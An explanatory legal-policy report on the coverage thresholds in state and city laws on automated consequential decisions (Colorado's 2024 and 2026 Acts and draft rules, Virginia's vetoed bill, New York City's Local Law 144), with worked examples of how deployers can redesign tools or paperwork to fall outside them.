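# Designing AI recommendations to fall just below legal thresholds for consequential decisions

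## What decision laws cover and how a tool can fall outside them

Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat, a treatment or a benefit. A decision law attaches duties to that use. It may require an employer to tell applicants that a program will score them, or an insurer to have a person review a refusal. Almost every decision now involves some software, so legislators rarely try to cover every use. They make the duties depend on how large a part the tool's output plays in the decision. The part it must play for the duties to apply is the law's trigger.

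An organisation that wants to avoid these duties can therefore keep the tool but stay outside the law's scope. It can reduce the output's role in the decision, or make that role look smaller. For example, it can change a hiring program's output from "reject" to a score of 41, replace the score with a written summary, or add a manager's signature. Any of these steps might change which law applies without changing who gets the job.

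### The duties, and why a company might avoid them

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a survey of American bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, finds that the most common approach is to regulate "consequential decisions". These are decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, such things as education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential government services. The bills usually bind both the developer, who builds or sells the tool, and the deployer, who uses it on people. A bank that uses a credit model is a deployer, and is also a developer if it built the model. The deployer mostly decides how the tool's output is used in a decision, and therefore whether that use meets the law's threshold.

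Five duties recur in these laws, though few laws impose all five. Notice requires the deployer to tell people that an automated tool will be used in a decision about them. Explanation requires the deployer to say afterwards, usually following a refusal, what part the tool played. Correction lets people point out errors in their records, such as an eviction on a rejected tenant's file that belongs to someone else with the same name. Human review puts the case before a person who can reverse the result. A bias audit tests whether the tool's outputs disadvantage a group, such as people of one sex or race. Colorado and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that give job applicants notice but require no bias audit, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026).

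Audits and reviews take money and staff time. Notice is cheap to send, but it lets a rejected applicant know that there may be something to complain about. In a letter to Virginia's senators, the American consumer group Consumer Reports (2025) argued that people need to know how companies make decisions about them to use existing civil rights and consumer laws. Those laws apply whether or not a tool meets a trigger, so an employer whose software unlawfully screens out women is liable either way, but the applicants are less likely to find out if the tool doesn't meet the trigger.

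The company also makes the first judgment about whether its own tool meets the trigger. Consumer Reports objected that a company that decided the Virginia bill did not cover its tool would not have to make any disclosure, and that an enforcer would have great difficulty spotting a wrong decision.

### Four grades of trigger

Rice and colleagues describe the trigger as the most debated and difficult question of scope for state lawmakers. The triggers in use or under discussion fall roughly into four grades, from narrowest to broadest.

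The narrowest laws apply only when a machine decides alone. For example, someone applies for a credit card and is refused within seconds, and no employee ever reads the application. Under such a law, involving an employee in the decision can be enough to put the tool outside the law's scope, unless the law also says how much the employee must do.

A somewhat broader trigger catches a tool that replaces human judgement even though a human remains in the process. For example, a clerk in a housing office might receive forty refusals each morning from a screening program and confirm every one without opening the files. The clerk makes the refusals official but adds no judgement. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as human involvement. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law puts people into automated processes, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note that some definitions require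 a "meaningful" role and so exclude people like this clerk, while their own deliberately includes people who have no real effect.

A still broader trigger covers tools whose output is the main factor in a decision. If a shop manager fills a vacancy using an interview, references and a software-scored personality test, and the test counts for 60 per cent, the law covers the tool even though the manager exercises real judgement. But the word "main" is ambiguous. If the test counts for 40 per cent, the interview for 35 and the references for 25, the test outweighs either of the other two but not both together. A deployer could therefore reduce the test's weight from 60 to 40 per cent and have a fair argument that the law no longer covers the tool.

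The broadest trigger covers any output that is more than a trivial (*de minimis*) factor in a decision. For example, a college admissions officer might read the whole application and also glance at a software estimate of how likely the applicant is to finish the degree. The estimate is covered because it tips a few close cases, even though it makes no difference to most. A spell-checker used on the rejection letter is not covered. Colorado's 2024 and 2026 Acts both have triggers towards the broad end of the range.

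Business groups have a serious case against broad triggers. They told legislators that a trigger such as "facilitating" a decision could cover calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling tools, and a company needs to know in advance what the law covers. Many bills partly address this by exempting calculators and spreadsheets, but a spreadsheet with a weighted formula can rank job candidates as well as any product sold for the purpose. Civil rights groups object to narrow triggers, because an organisation can avoid the law by having staff rubber-stamp whatever the software proposes. Rice and colleagues found that industry considered the compromise between the two, "substantial factor", unclear, while civil society considered it weak.

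A trigger's name is a poor guide to its grade. The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a bill, covered a tool only if its output served as "the principal basis" for a consequential decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using an output to decide without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human", regardless of the output's weight. The shop manager's 60 per cent would seem to meet a main-factor test, but a manager who gives the test score real thought is outside the bill even if the score's weight is 90 per cent.

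Whether the housing clerk's tool falls outside the bill depends on how the word "or" is read. If the drafters meant a decision with neither review nor meaningful thought, any review exempts the tool, and the bill covers only cases close to the midnight credit refusal. If lacking either one is enough, the bill still applies despite the clerk's forty clicks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, took "principal basis" to mean that a system operates without human oversight, which is closer to the first reading.

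The bill also exempted tools intended for a "narrow procedural task" or for a task "preparatory" to an assessment. Consumer Reports warned that a company might describe résumé scoring as a narrow procedural task. The bill covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them, so a developer might avoid coverage by marketing its product as "assisting" with decisions.

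Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April (Plural Policy, 2025). The Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025) cites the burden on small firms without large legal departments and the existing laws on discrimination and privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for a veto on much the same grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) because it thought the bill had too many loopholes to protect anyone. The bill's very narrow trigger thus lost it the support of consumer advocates, while businesses still objected to the duties it placed on the companies it covered.

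### What the tool produces and who sees it

The form of a tool's output affects how much of the tool's work the decision-maker can see. The person being assessed usually sees none of it. Consumer Reports pointed out that a prospective tenant deals with the landlord, not with the system that rates tenants.

| Form of output | Example | What the decision-maker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Decline" | The proposed decision, sometimes with reasons |
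| Score | 62 out of 100 | A number, which the reader must turn into a decision |
| Class | "High risk", or a red flag | A label; the score and the cut-off behind it may stay hidden |
| Ranking | 200 applicants in order | The whole list in principle, the first page or two in practice |
| Filter | 30 applicants out of 200 | The 30 who passed |
| Summary | A paragraph on each applicant | The points the software selected, often in place of the full file |

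A recommendation looks the most like a decision and a summary the least, so a deployer worried about triggering a law may want to choose an output lower in the table. But an output that looks less like a decision can still decide what happens to someone. In the filter example, a recruiter may think hard about the 30 names and choose freely among them, but the software alone decided about the other 170.

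Whether a law treats the filter that way depends on how it defines "the decision". In an example from Crootof and colleagues, no human takes part any more in a lift's task if that task is moving the car to the right floor, but the passenger still does most of the deciding if it includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a recruiter who sees only the filtered résumés decides whom to hire but has no part in deciding whom to consider. The law firm ZwillGen writes in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) that software filtering out résumés before any human reads them is "almost certainly in scope" of Colorado's 2026 Act.

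### Reducing the influence or changing the label

An output's influence is how much the decisions people reach with it differ from the ones they would reach without it. Some redesigns lower this influence, while others leave it unchanged.

Suppose two letting agencies use the same screening software, and both want to fall outside a law with a main-factor trigger. At the first agency, staff now read each application and write down a provisional decision before they open the score. This has probably reduced the score's influence. The second agency changes only its paperwork. It renames the "recommendation" an "insight", adds a signature line to the form, and states in its manual that staff always use their own judgement. Its staff still see the same verdict at the same point in the process.

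What the first agency did may be what the legislator wanted. If a law exists to prevent people from losing a home solely because of a machine's recommendation, an agency that goes back to reading applications serves the law's purpose by leaving its scope. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar medical case as regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging an activity so that lighter rules apply. American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis, the team worked with regulatory officials to make sure the system qualified as decision support. Congress had drawn that line, and a doctor who can check the basis for an alert has a chance to catch a bad one. Crootof and colleagues worry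 that the exemption depends on the designer's intent, without requiring that the doctor's review be effective or that the process need a doctor in order to run.

A company's motive does little to show whether a redesign actually reduced its tool's influence. A company may reduce that influence only to avoid paying for an audit, while one that sincerely believes adding a signature line is enough may have changed nothing. ZwillGen similarly thinks that coverage under Colorado's 2026 Act will probably depend on how human review works in practice, though a deployer might argue that its tool is outside the law if reviewers check every output against the inputs and judge independently. Even when a company does reduce the tool's influence, applicants may lose the right to notice while the tool still changes the outcome in some cases.

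### Why agreement does not show influence

The easiest figure for deployers to produce is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the tool's output. A high rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

A reviewer might handle 100 loan applications with the tool's recommendation on the screen and follow it in 90. The agreement rate is then 90 per cent, and the override rate, the share of cases decided against the recommendation, is 10 per cent. If the reviewer would have made the same 100 decisions without seeing the recommendations, the tool had no influence, and the agreement rate was high because the reviewer and the tool were using the same payslips and debts. If the reviewer working alone would have matched the recommendations in only 50 cases, seeing them changed at least 40 decisions. The company's log would show 90 matches and 10 overrides either way,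 so the two situations can be told apart only by a comparison with decisions made without the tool.

Psychologists describe two ways an output can sway someone who means to judge independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and to look less hard for evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen beforehand to pull a person's own estimate toward it.

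Anchoring can affect a decision even when the reviewer overrides the recommendation. Suppose a nurse assessing a patient for home care would have approved eight hours a day without the software. The software suggests two, and the nurse, who thinks that far too low, approves five. The log records an override, but the patient gets three hours a day less than the nurse would have approved alone.

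## Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado has passed two laws on the use of AI in consequential decisions, but neither had taken effect by the start of December 2026. In May 2026 the legislature repealed the first, Senate Bill 24-205, and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The trigger for coverage changed from "substantial factor" to "materially influence". The new phrase can be read in several ways, and the attorney general's office has spent months trying to write rules that settle on one. Much of the argument is about whether a company that scores people with software can stay outside the Act by having an employee look at the file as well.

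### The 2024 Act and its repeal

The 2024 Act covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The definition expressly included any prediction or recommendation about a person that the deployer used as a basis for deciding.

The important word was "capable". Suppose a bank's software rates a loan applicant as a poor risk, and the loan officer refuses the loan because the applicant has no income. The rating made no difference, but it could have made one, so the bank would probably have had to comply with the Act. A bank could also work out in advance whether the Act applied by looking at what the tool produced and when staff saw it.

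The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the 2024 Act the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. The legislature postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026), and on 14 May, before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill to replace it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, and focuses on telling people about decisions that went against them.

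Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April and that enforcement is suspended. The suspension is unlikely to protect anyone from the new Act, because the suit challenged the old one and in October the attorney general's office was still explaining to businesses how it would use its discretion from January. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise treated 1 January as the real start of compliance.

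### What the 2026 Act covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, very broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces a prediction, ranking, score or other information that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. That definition alone would cover most of the software in a personnel office. The Act then excludes some technologies, including calculators, databases, tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. Even a spreadsheet of this kind that ranks job candidates therefore seems to be exempt. The Act's duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which is any remaining ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision.

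To materially influence a decision, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in making it and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. The first condition concerns the output's weight, but the Act doesn't define "de minimis" or set a numerical threshold.

The second condition looks harder to meet than the 2024 Act's test, because "affects" has replaced "capable of altering". The bank that refused an applicant with no income can now argue that its rating affected nothing. But the list of examples supports a broader reading, in which scoring a person is itself a way of affecting the outcome, so any tool that scores applicants meets the condition. The words about altering "how" someone decides also support this reading, because they point to the process more than to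 the result. On the narrower reading, the list only describes the means of affecting an outcome, and the attorney general would still have to show that the score changed what happened to the applicant.

The timing of the duties makes the stricter reading awkward. A deployer must notify people before it uses a covered tool, when nobody knows how each decision will turn out. If coverage depended on whether the score changed each result, a company would learn only afterwards whom it should have notified. It could notify everyone, but a company trying to stay outside the Act is unlikely to do that.

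The Act excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" from material influence. "Incidental" and "trivial" add little to "de minimis", but "clerical" describes the kind of work a tool does, and clerical work can decide a case. A housing charity's software might sort applications by arrival date and set aside those with missing documents. If staff review only the first 200 complete files, the software strongly affects who gets a flat. The charity could cite the exclusion, and the attorney general could reply that the software constrained the choice, which the Act lists as a form of influence.

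General chatbots have their own exemption. It covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. To qualify, no "person" may have contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit such use. This is reasonable for the developer, because a company with millions of users cannot prepare documentation for every decision that one of them might make with its chatbot.

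The exemption is harder to justify when the user ignores the policy. Suppose a restaurant manager pastes thirty job applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The policy forbids this, so the second condition is met. The first condition depends on whether the manager counts as a "person". If so, the manager intended this use and the exemption does not apply. If the word refers only to the chatbot's suppliers, the manager owes the applicants nothing under the Act, because the developer banned what the manager did. The broader reading is more natural, since the Act does not limit "a person" to developers. But the exemption does not require the developer to enforce its policy or look for breaches, so few such uses are likely to be discovered.

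### Duties, records and enforcement

A developer must tell deployers what a covered tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it. A deployer must give notice before using the tool, though a prominent link or sign is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has thirty days to send a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then correct factual errors, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

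Some organisations are exempt from most of the Act's requirements, whatever their tools do. The Act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms. It exempts most health-care providers and health plans except when they make employment decisions, though it requires a shorter set of disclosures for financial assistance. It does not exempt small firms, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also applies to nonprofits.

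The record-keeping duty has a gap that can make it hard to check whether a company has read the trigger correctly. A deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. But the Act defines a deployer as someone who deploys a *covered* tool. A firm that decides its scores don't materially influence any decision will also conclude that it isn't a deployer, and so doesn't have to record the scores, who saw them, or how it reached that view. If the firm is wrong, it has broken the record-keeping rule along with the others, but the evidence may be gone.

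A company might also have someone else run the software. If a staffing agency uses the scoring tool and an employer hires from the agency's list, the Act does not make clear which of them must notify the applicants. The attorney general's office asked for comments on this in August.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Rejected applicants keep their rights under discrimination law but gain no new right to sue. If a violation seems fixable, the attorney general must notify the firm and give it sixty days to fix the violation before suing. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires in January 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

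This makes a narrow reading of the trigger fairly safe for a firm with a borderline tool. If the attorney general disagrees, the firm will probably get a letter and two months to start complying. A firm that privately concluded the Act applied and carried on anyway would be in a worse position, because its violation would be knowing.

### Two standards for "materially influence"

The Act allows but does not require the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" by rule. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two alternative standards and invited comment on which to adopt. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips said the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

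Both standards contain the same rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws unless the other side proves otherwise. It applies to an output that narrows the options, sets a threshold, or ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation or prediction. The Department would presume that such an output materially influenced a decision if three things are true:

- The output is about the individual concerned.
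- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the information the decision-maker saw.
- The outcome is consistent with it.

The attorney general therefore would not have to prove what a recruiter was thinking. But a presumption that depends on agreement with the output misses some influence. It probably would not arise for the nurse who overrode the home-care software but approved fewer hours because of it.

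The standards differ on how small a factor must be to count as de minimis and on what evidence a deployer can use to rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A de minimis factor | Has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact | Is "not a substantial factor" |
| If other factors counted for more | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if they counted for significantly more |
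| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before the output was available, never viewed it, or decided against it; or a documented, consistently applied cut-off settled the case; or other persuasive evidence of independent judgement | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with that information, and the decision-maker had both the authority and the knowledge to decide on it |

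Suppose a landlord choosing tenants gives a software score 15 per cent of the weight and divides the rest between income and references. The score decides close cases, so it is more than trifling and Standard 1 covers it. Under Standard 2, the landlord can argue that income and references played a significantly larger role, and has a good chance of staying outside the Act.

Standard 2 brings back "substantial factor" without defining it, three months after the legislature repealed the term. If the phrase kept its 2024 meaning, an output that assisted a decision would be de minimis only if it could not have altered the outcome, and Standard 2 would be about as broad as Standard 1. That reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence about a significantly larger role. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, Standard 2 would treat as de minimis the many outputs that are more than trifling but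 less than substantial.

A consumer group could object that "de minimis" does not cover that much, and that the legislature removed "substantial factor" from the statute. A business could answer that the legislature wanted a narrower law, which is how both Davis Polk and the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describe the result. The objection seems stronger on the wording of the trigger, because the legislature cut many duties but chose a phrase that usually means "more than negligible".

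### A score of 41 under each standard

A wholesaler in Denver is hiring a warehouse supervisor. Its software scores each application out of 100. The recruiter opens one application, sees a score of 41, reads the CV for two minutes and rejects the applicant, noting "short spells in last three jobs".

The presumption probably arises under either standard, because the score is about this applicant and the recruiter saw it before deciding. It is slightly less obvious that the rejection is "consistent" with a 41, because a number is not a proposed decision. If the recruiter usually interviews people who score above 60, the rejection is plainly consistent. If the wholesaler has never said what counts as a low score, it can argue that a 41 fits an interview as well as a rejection. It could not argue this if the tool had shown the word "reject", but the argument is weak if low scorers rarely get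 interviews.

Under Standard 1 the wholesaler would struggle to rebut the presumption, because the recruiter saw the score before recording any judgement and did not go against it. If the applicant had lacked a forklift licence that the wholesaler requires of everyone, that would probably be enough to rebut it. Otherwise the wholesaler needs "other persuasive evidence" of independent judgement, and a note written after the recruiter saw the 41 is not very persuasive. The Act would probably apply, and the applicant would get a letter explaining the score's role.

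The wholesaler's position is much better under Standard 2. The recruiter read the CV, which is substantial information other than the score, even though the software used the same document. The applicant's three short jobs are consistent with a rejection. The recruiter has hired warehouse staff for ten years and could have invited the applicant anyway. The wholesaler can also argue that the CV counted for far more than the score. The wholesaler would probably be outside the Act, and the applicant would not be told about the software.

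Suppose the score did sway the recruiter. If the software had shown 78, the recruiter would have read the same CV, noticed that the applicant was running a night shift at twenty-six, and offered an interview. The wholesaler could still produce the same evidence on all four points. Most CVs contain some details consistent with rejection and others consistent with an interview, so the consistency condition rules out little. The recruiter has the same authority and expertise whatever the score.

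Only the word "independent" could exclude this case, if it means that the score had no effect on how the recruiter read the CV. But the recruiter may sincerely believe it had none, and nothing in the file would contradict that. So a recruiter swayed by the score could meet every rebuttal condition of Standard 2 without the wholesaler having to change its process.

The wholesaler could still lose, because the conditions describe evidence that "may" rebut the presumption, and the attorney general could argue that the score was a substantial factor. To show that, the attorney general would need to know how the recruiter treats similar CVs when the score is high, low or hidden, and the wholesaler may not have kept records of this.

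It is harder to use Standard 1's first route without reducing the tool's influence. If the recruiter writes "interview" or "reject" before the software reveals the score, the score cannot have affected that entry. If the recruiter then changes "interview" to "reject", anyone reading the log can see the score's likely effect. But this requires somebody to read every application first, which, for an employer with 2,000 applicants, removes much of the reason to buy the software. Such an employer would more likely accept that the Act applies, post a notice and send the letters.

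Standard 1 also has a weak spot, because it accepts evidence that the decision-maker "did not view" the output. A recruiter who sees only the applicants that a filter passed has never viewed its output for the rest. A deployer could try that argument, although the Department presumably didn't mean to excuse filters, since the presumption expressly covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees.

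### The draft rules and human review

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the draft published with the two standards in August, includes examples of letters to people who received unfavorable decisions. One describes a hiring score that counts equally with the interviewers' scores, and another describes promotion recommendations that two human reviewers check. The examples show what a letter should contain in cases where the Act is assumed to apply, so they don't settle where the threshold lies. But they would be odd choices if the Department thought that human review normally took a tool outside the Act.

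The same draft sets demanding rules for the human review that a person can request after an adverse decision. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and is not that person's subordinate. ADMT may not assist in the review, and the deployer must record when it took place, what evidence was available and why the reviewer decided as they did. The Act also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". Standard 2 contains none of these requirements, so the recruiter who saw the 41 and made the decision can also carry out the independent review that rebuts the presumption. A firm could therefore avoid the Act by doing a lighter review than it would have to offer if the Act applied.

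The Department issued an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed its "decision to adopt Standard 2". By this account, the draft keeps the presumption and the test of whether other factors played a "significantly larger role". It also accepts consistently applied cut-offs (taken from Standard 1), independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision as rebuttal evidence. The Chamber has a stake in the outcome, but it also attacked the draft at length, so it had little reason to exaggerate what it had won.

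The reference to evidence from the time of the decision gives firms some reason to keep notes even if they think they are outside the Act. Notes that record only the decision and a reason for it would not show whether the score swayed the recruiter. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on the interim draft, the researcher Kerry Thornhill asks for fuller records, made at the time, that show what the human decision-maker actually considered. Such records would help most if they also showed whether the recruiter opened the score before the CV.

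### The dispute over the presumption

Crenshaw's main objection is that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds still triggers it, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber is right that agreement does not show influence, and accuracy alone can produce a lot of agreement. If a loan officer and a program each correctly approve or refuse 90 per cent of applications, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent (both right on 81, both wrong on 1). The presumption would arise in all of those cases if the officer had looked at the program's output.

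The Chamber's proposed replacement would drop consistency with the outcome and depend instead on whether the reviewer had authority, understood the subject, reviewed relevant information independently and could reject the result. This doesn't measure causation either, since the recruiter swayed by the 41 meets those conditions as easily as one who ignored it. The current indicator catches too many independent reviewers, but the replacement would miss too many who were swayed.

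Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to have humans review outputs at all. This argument has some force against Standard 1, under which reading the CV after seeing the score does little to help the wholesaler. It is much weaker against Standard 2, where an independent review is the main way to rebut the presumption. But a firm still has to pay for that review and be ready to prove it happened, and Crenshaw complains that the Department has published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses.

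Other trade groups want human involvement to determine whether software materially influences a decision. In July, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argued that the rules should adopt a standard of meaningful human involvement because the Act leaves "non-de minimis" undefined. In September, SIFMA (2026) backed a strengthened version of Standard 2 and asked the Department to recognise that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That point is fair where the software only chooses which files get a full reading and the reader doesn't know why they were chosen, but it is weaker where the reader knows that the software flagged a file as suspicious.

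The technology trade group CCIA (2026) pointed out that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, which requires a tool to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A company operating in both states would have to treat the same tool differently in each. CCIA asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act where a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person refers to the output. But the housing clerk who confirms refusals without opening the files may also have full decision authority.

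CTA, another technology trade group, would exclude outputs "meant to be used as optional reference material". That would make coverage depend partly on how the deployer describes the output, so the letting agency that changed only its paperwork could qualify for the exclusion.

Consumer groups think the rules already leave deployers too much room to avoid responsibility. In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments, which EPIC (2026) described as a call to close loopholes in the statute. In October, the three groups called the draft a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. According to EPIC, its counsel Kara Williams testified at the 26 October hearing that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

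The case for a presumption is strong because the wholesaler holds the evidence. It knows what its recruiter saw and when, while the applicant may not know that the software exists. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to show what the recruiter would have done without the score, using records that the firm may not have kept. Wrongly covering a tool also does less harm than wrongly leaving one out. In the first case, the firm sends letters and sometimes reconsiders a decision that its staff made independently, while in the second, a person whom the score harmed may never find out. The letters and reviews are a real expense for an employer with thousands of applicants, but this comparison still favours keeping the presumption. It also favours Standard 1's rebuttal evidence, a judgement recorded before anyone sees the score, because a firm would find that much harder to produce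 if the score had made the decision.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes and more time at the hearing. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw noted that this statement would not bind the office later.

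The Department does not appear to have adopted final rules by late November. The Act sets 1 January as its effective date without conditions, although Davis Polk writes that it takes effect then provided the attorney general has finished the required rules. Those rules concern disclosures and consumers' rights. If the Department adopts them and leaves "materially influence" for later, companies will have to judge their own tools by the two conditions in the statute.

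## New York City: a hiring law that covers only the most heavily weighted score

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since 5 July 2023, so there is a record of how employers responded to its threshold for coverage. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society. An employer may not use a covered tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines for violations range from $500 to $1,500 a day.

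The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a recruiter who consults a score before drawing up every shortlist is getting substantial assistance. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave the phrase a much narrower meaning. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets the trigger in only three situations:

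- It relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
- It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) observed that employers could apparently use the same tool without an audit in any other situation.

### How the wording changed

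The department published a first draft of its rules in September 2022 and a second in December. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), which contains the second draft, says the department changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure it is focused". The department had received comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organisations. The notice does not identify who asked for this change, but employers and developers had the most to gain from it.

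The final rule of April 2023 repeated the December draft's three situations word for word. The draft had covered software only if its developers had refined it by cross-validation or with training and testing data. The final rule dropped that condition, so the law covers more kinds of software, but an employer can still take any of them out of scope by changing how it uses the output.

The department also added a sentence to one of its examples, in which an employer uses a tool to screen résumés and schedule interviews. The added sentence clarifies that the employer needs an audit even though it uses the tool only at an early stage and not for the final decision. This helps with filters, because the employer relies solely on the output for every applicant the software rejects before anyone reads the résumé.

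### Moving a score from 40 to 33 per cent

Suppose a hotel group ranks applicants for a front-desk job on a software score, an interview and a work sample, each marked out of 100. The score counts for 40 per cent and the other two for 30 per cent each. Because the score outweighs each of the others, the group needs an audit and has to send notices. It then cuts the score's weight to 33 per cent and raises the others to 33.5 per cent each. The score now weighs less than either of them, so the group no longer needs the audit or has to send the notices.

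The new weights barely change the ranking. Suppose Ana scores higher on the software, while Ben does better on the interview and work sample. Under the old weights, Ana ranks higher if her lead on the software score is more than 1.5 times Ben's average lead on the other two (60 divided by 40). Under the new weights, it must be more than about 2.03 times his average lead (67 divided by 33). Their order changes only if the ratio falls between those figures. For example, if the software gives Ana 80 and Ben 60, and Ana gets 60 and Ben 70 on each of the other two, Ana wins by 68 to 66 under the old weights and loses by 66.6 to 66.7 under the new ones. If the software had given Ana 85, she would have won under both.

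How often this happens depends on how the marks are distributed. If the three criteria are unrelated and their marks follow bell curves of equal width, about 5 per cent of all pairs of applicants change places. If the criteria tend to agree, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, about 2 per cent do. First place can change more often in a large field, because the leading candidates' scores are usually close together.

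The score's influence can be estimated in the same way, by comparing each ranking with one that leaves out the software and weights the interview and work sample equally. The table assumes that the criteria are unrelated.

| Weights: score, interview, work sample | Does the law apply? | Pairs of applicants whose order the score reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 30 | Yes | 24% |
| 33, 33.5, 33.5 | No | 19% |
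| 10, 45, 45 | No | 5% |
| 40, with the other two averaged into one mark worth 60 | No | 24% |

Cutting the weight to 33 per cent reduces the score's influence by only about a fifth, but it removes all of the hotel's duties under this law. The last row is worse, because the hotel gets the same ranking as in the first row and avoids the law by counting two criteria as one. The department could object that an interview and a work sample are clearly different criteria, but its rule does not define "criterion".

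A score's stated weight can also differ from its actual effect on the ranking. Suppose the interviewers give nearly everyone between 65 and 75, while the software's scores run from 20 to 90. If the software's score has a weight of 33 per cent, it can move an applicant's total by 23 points, while the interview can move it by little more than three. The software then largely determines the order even though it has the lowest stated weight. The rule does not specify whether "weighted" refers to the employer's formula or to the score's actual effect.

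The weight an employer gives a score does not affect what an audit would show about it. For a scoring tool, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. In the department's example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3 per cent of men and 44.7 per cent of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The ratio would be the same if the employer gave the score a weight of 33 per cent or 10 per cent.

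With the weighting test, an employer that uses a scoring formula can check in advance whether the law applies, without having to guess what its recruiters are thinking. A hotel that cuts the software's weight to 10 per cent falls outside the law, and it really has reduced the software's role. But a hotel that stops at 33 per cent also falls outside, so it has no legal incentive to cut the weight further.

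### When nobody assigns a weight

The test is much harder to apply when a recruiter looks at a score and a CV together. The Denver recruiter who saw a 41, read the CV and rejected the applicant would probably trigger Colorado's proposed presumption. Under New York's test, the same recruiter did not rely solely on the score and had reached no earlier conclusion for it to overrule, so the department would have to show that the score counted for more than anything in the CV. The employer could reply that it never assigned any weights.

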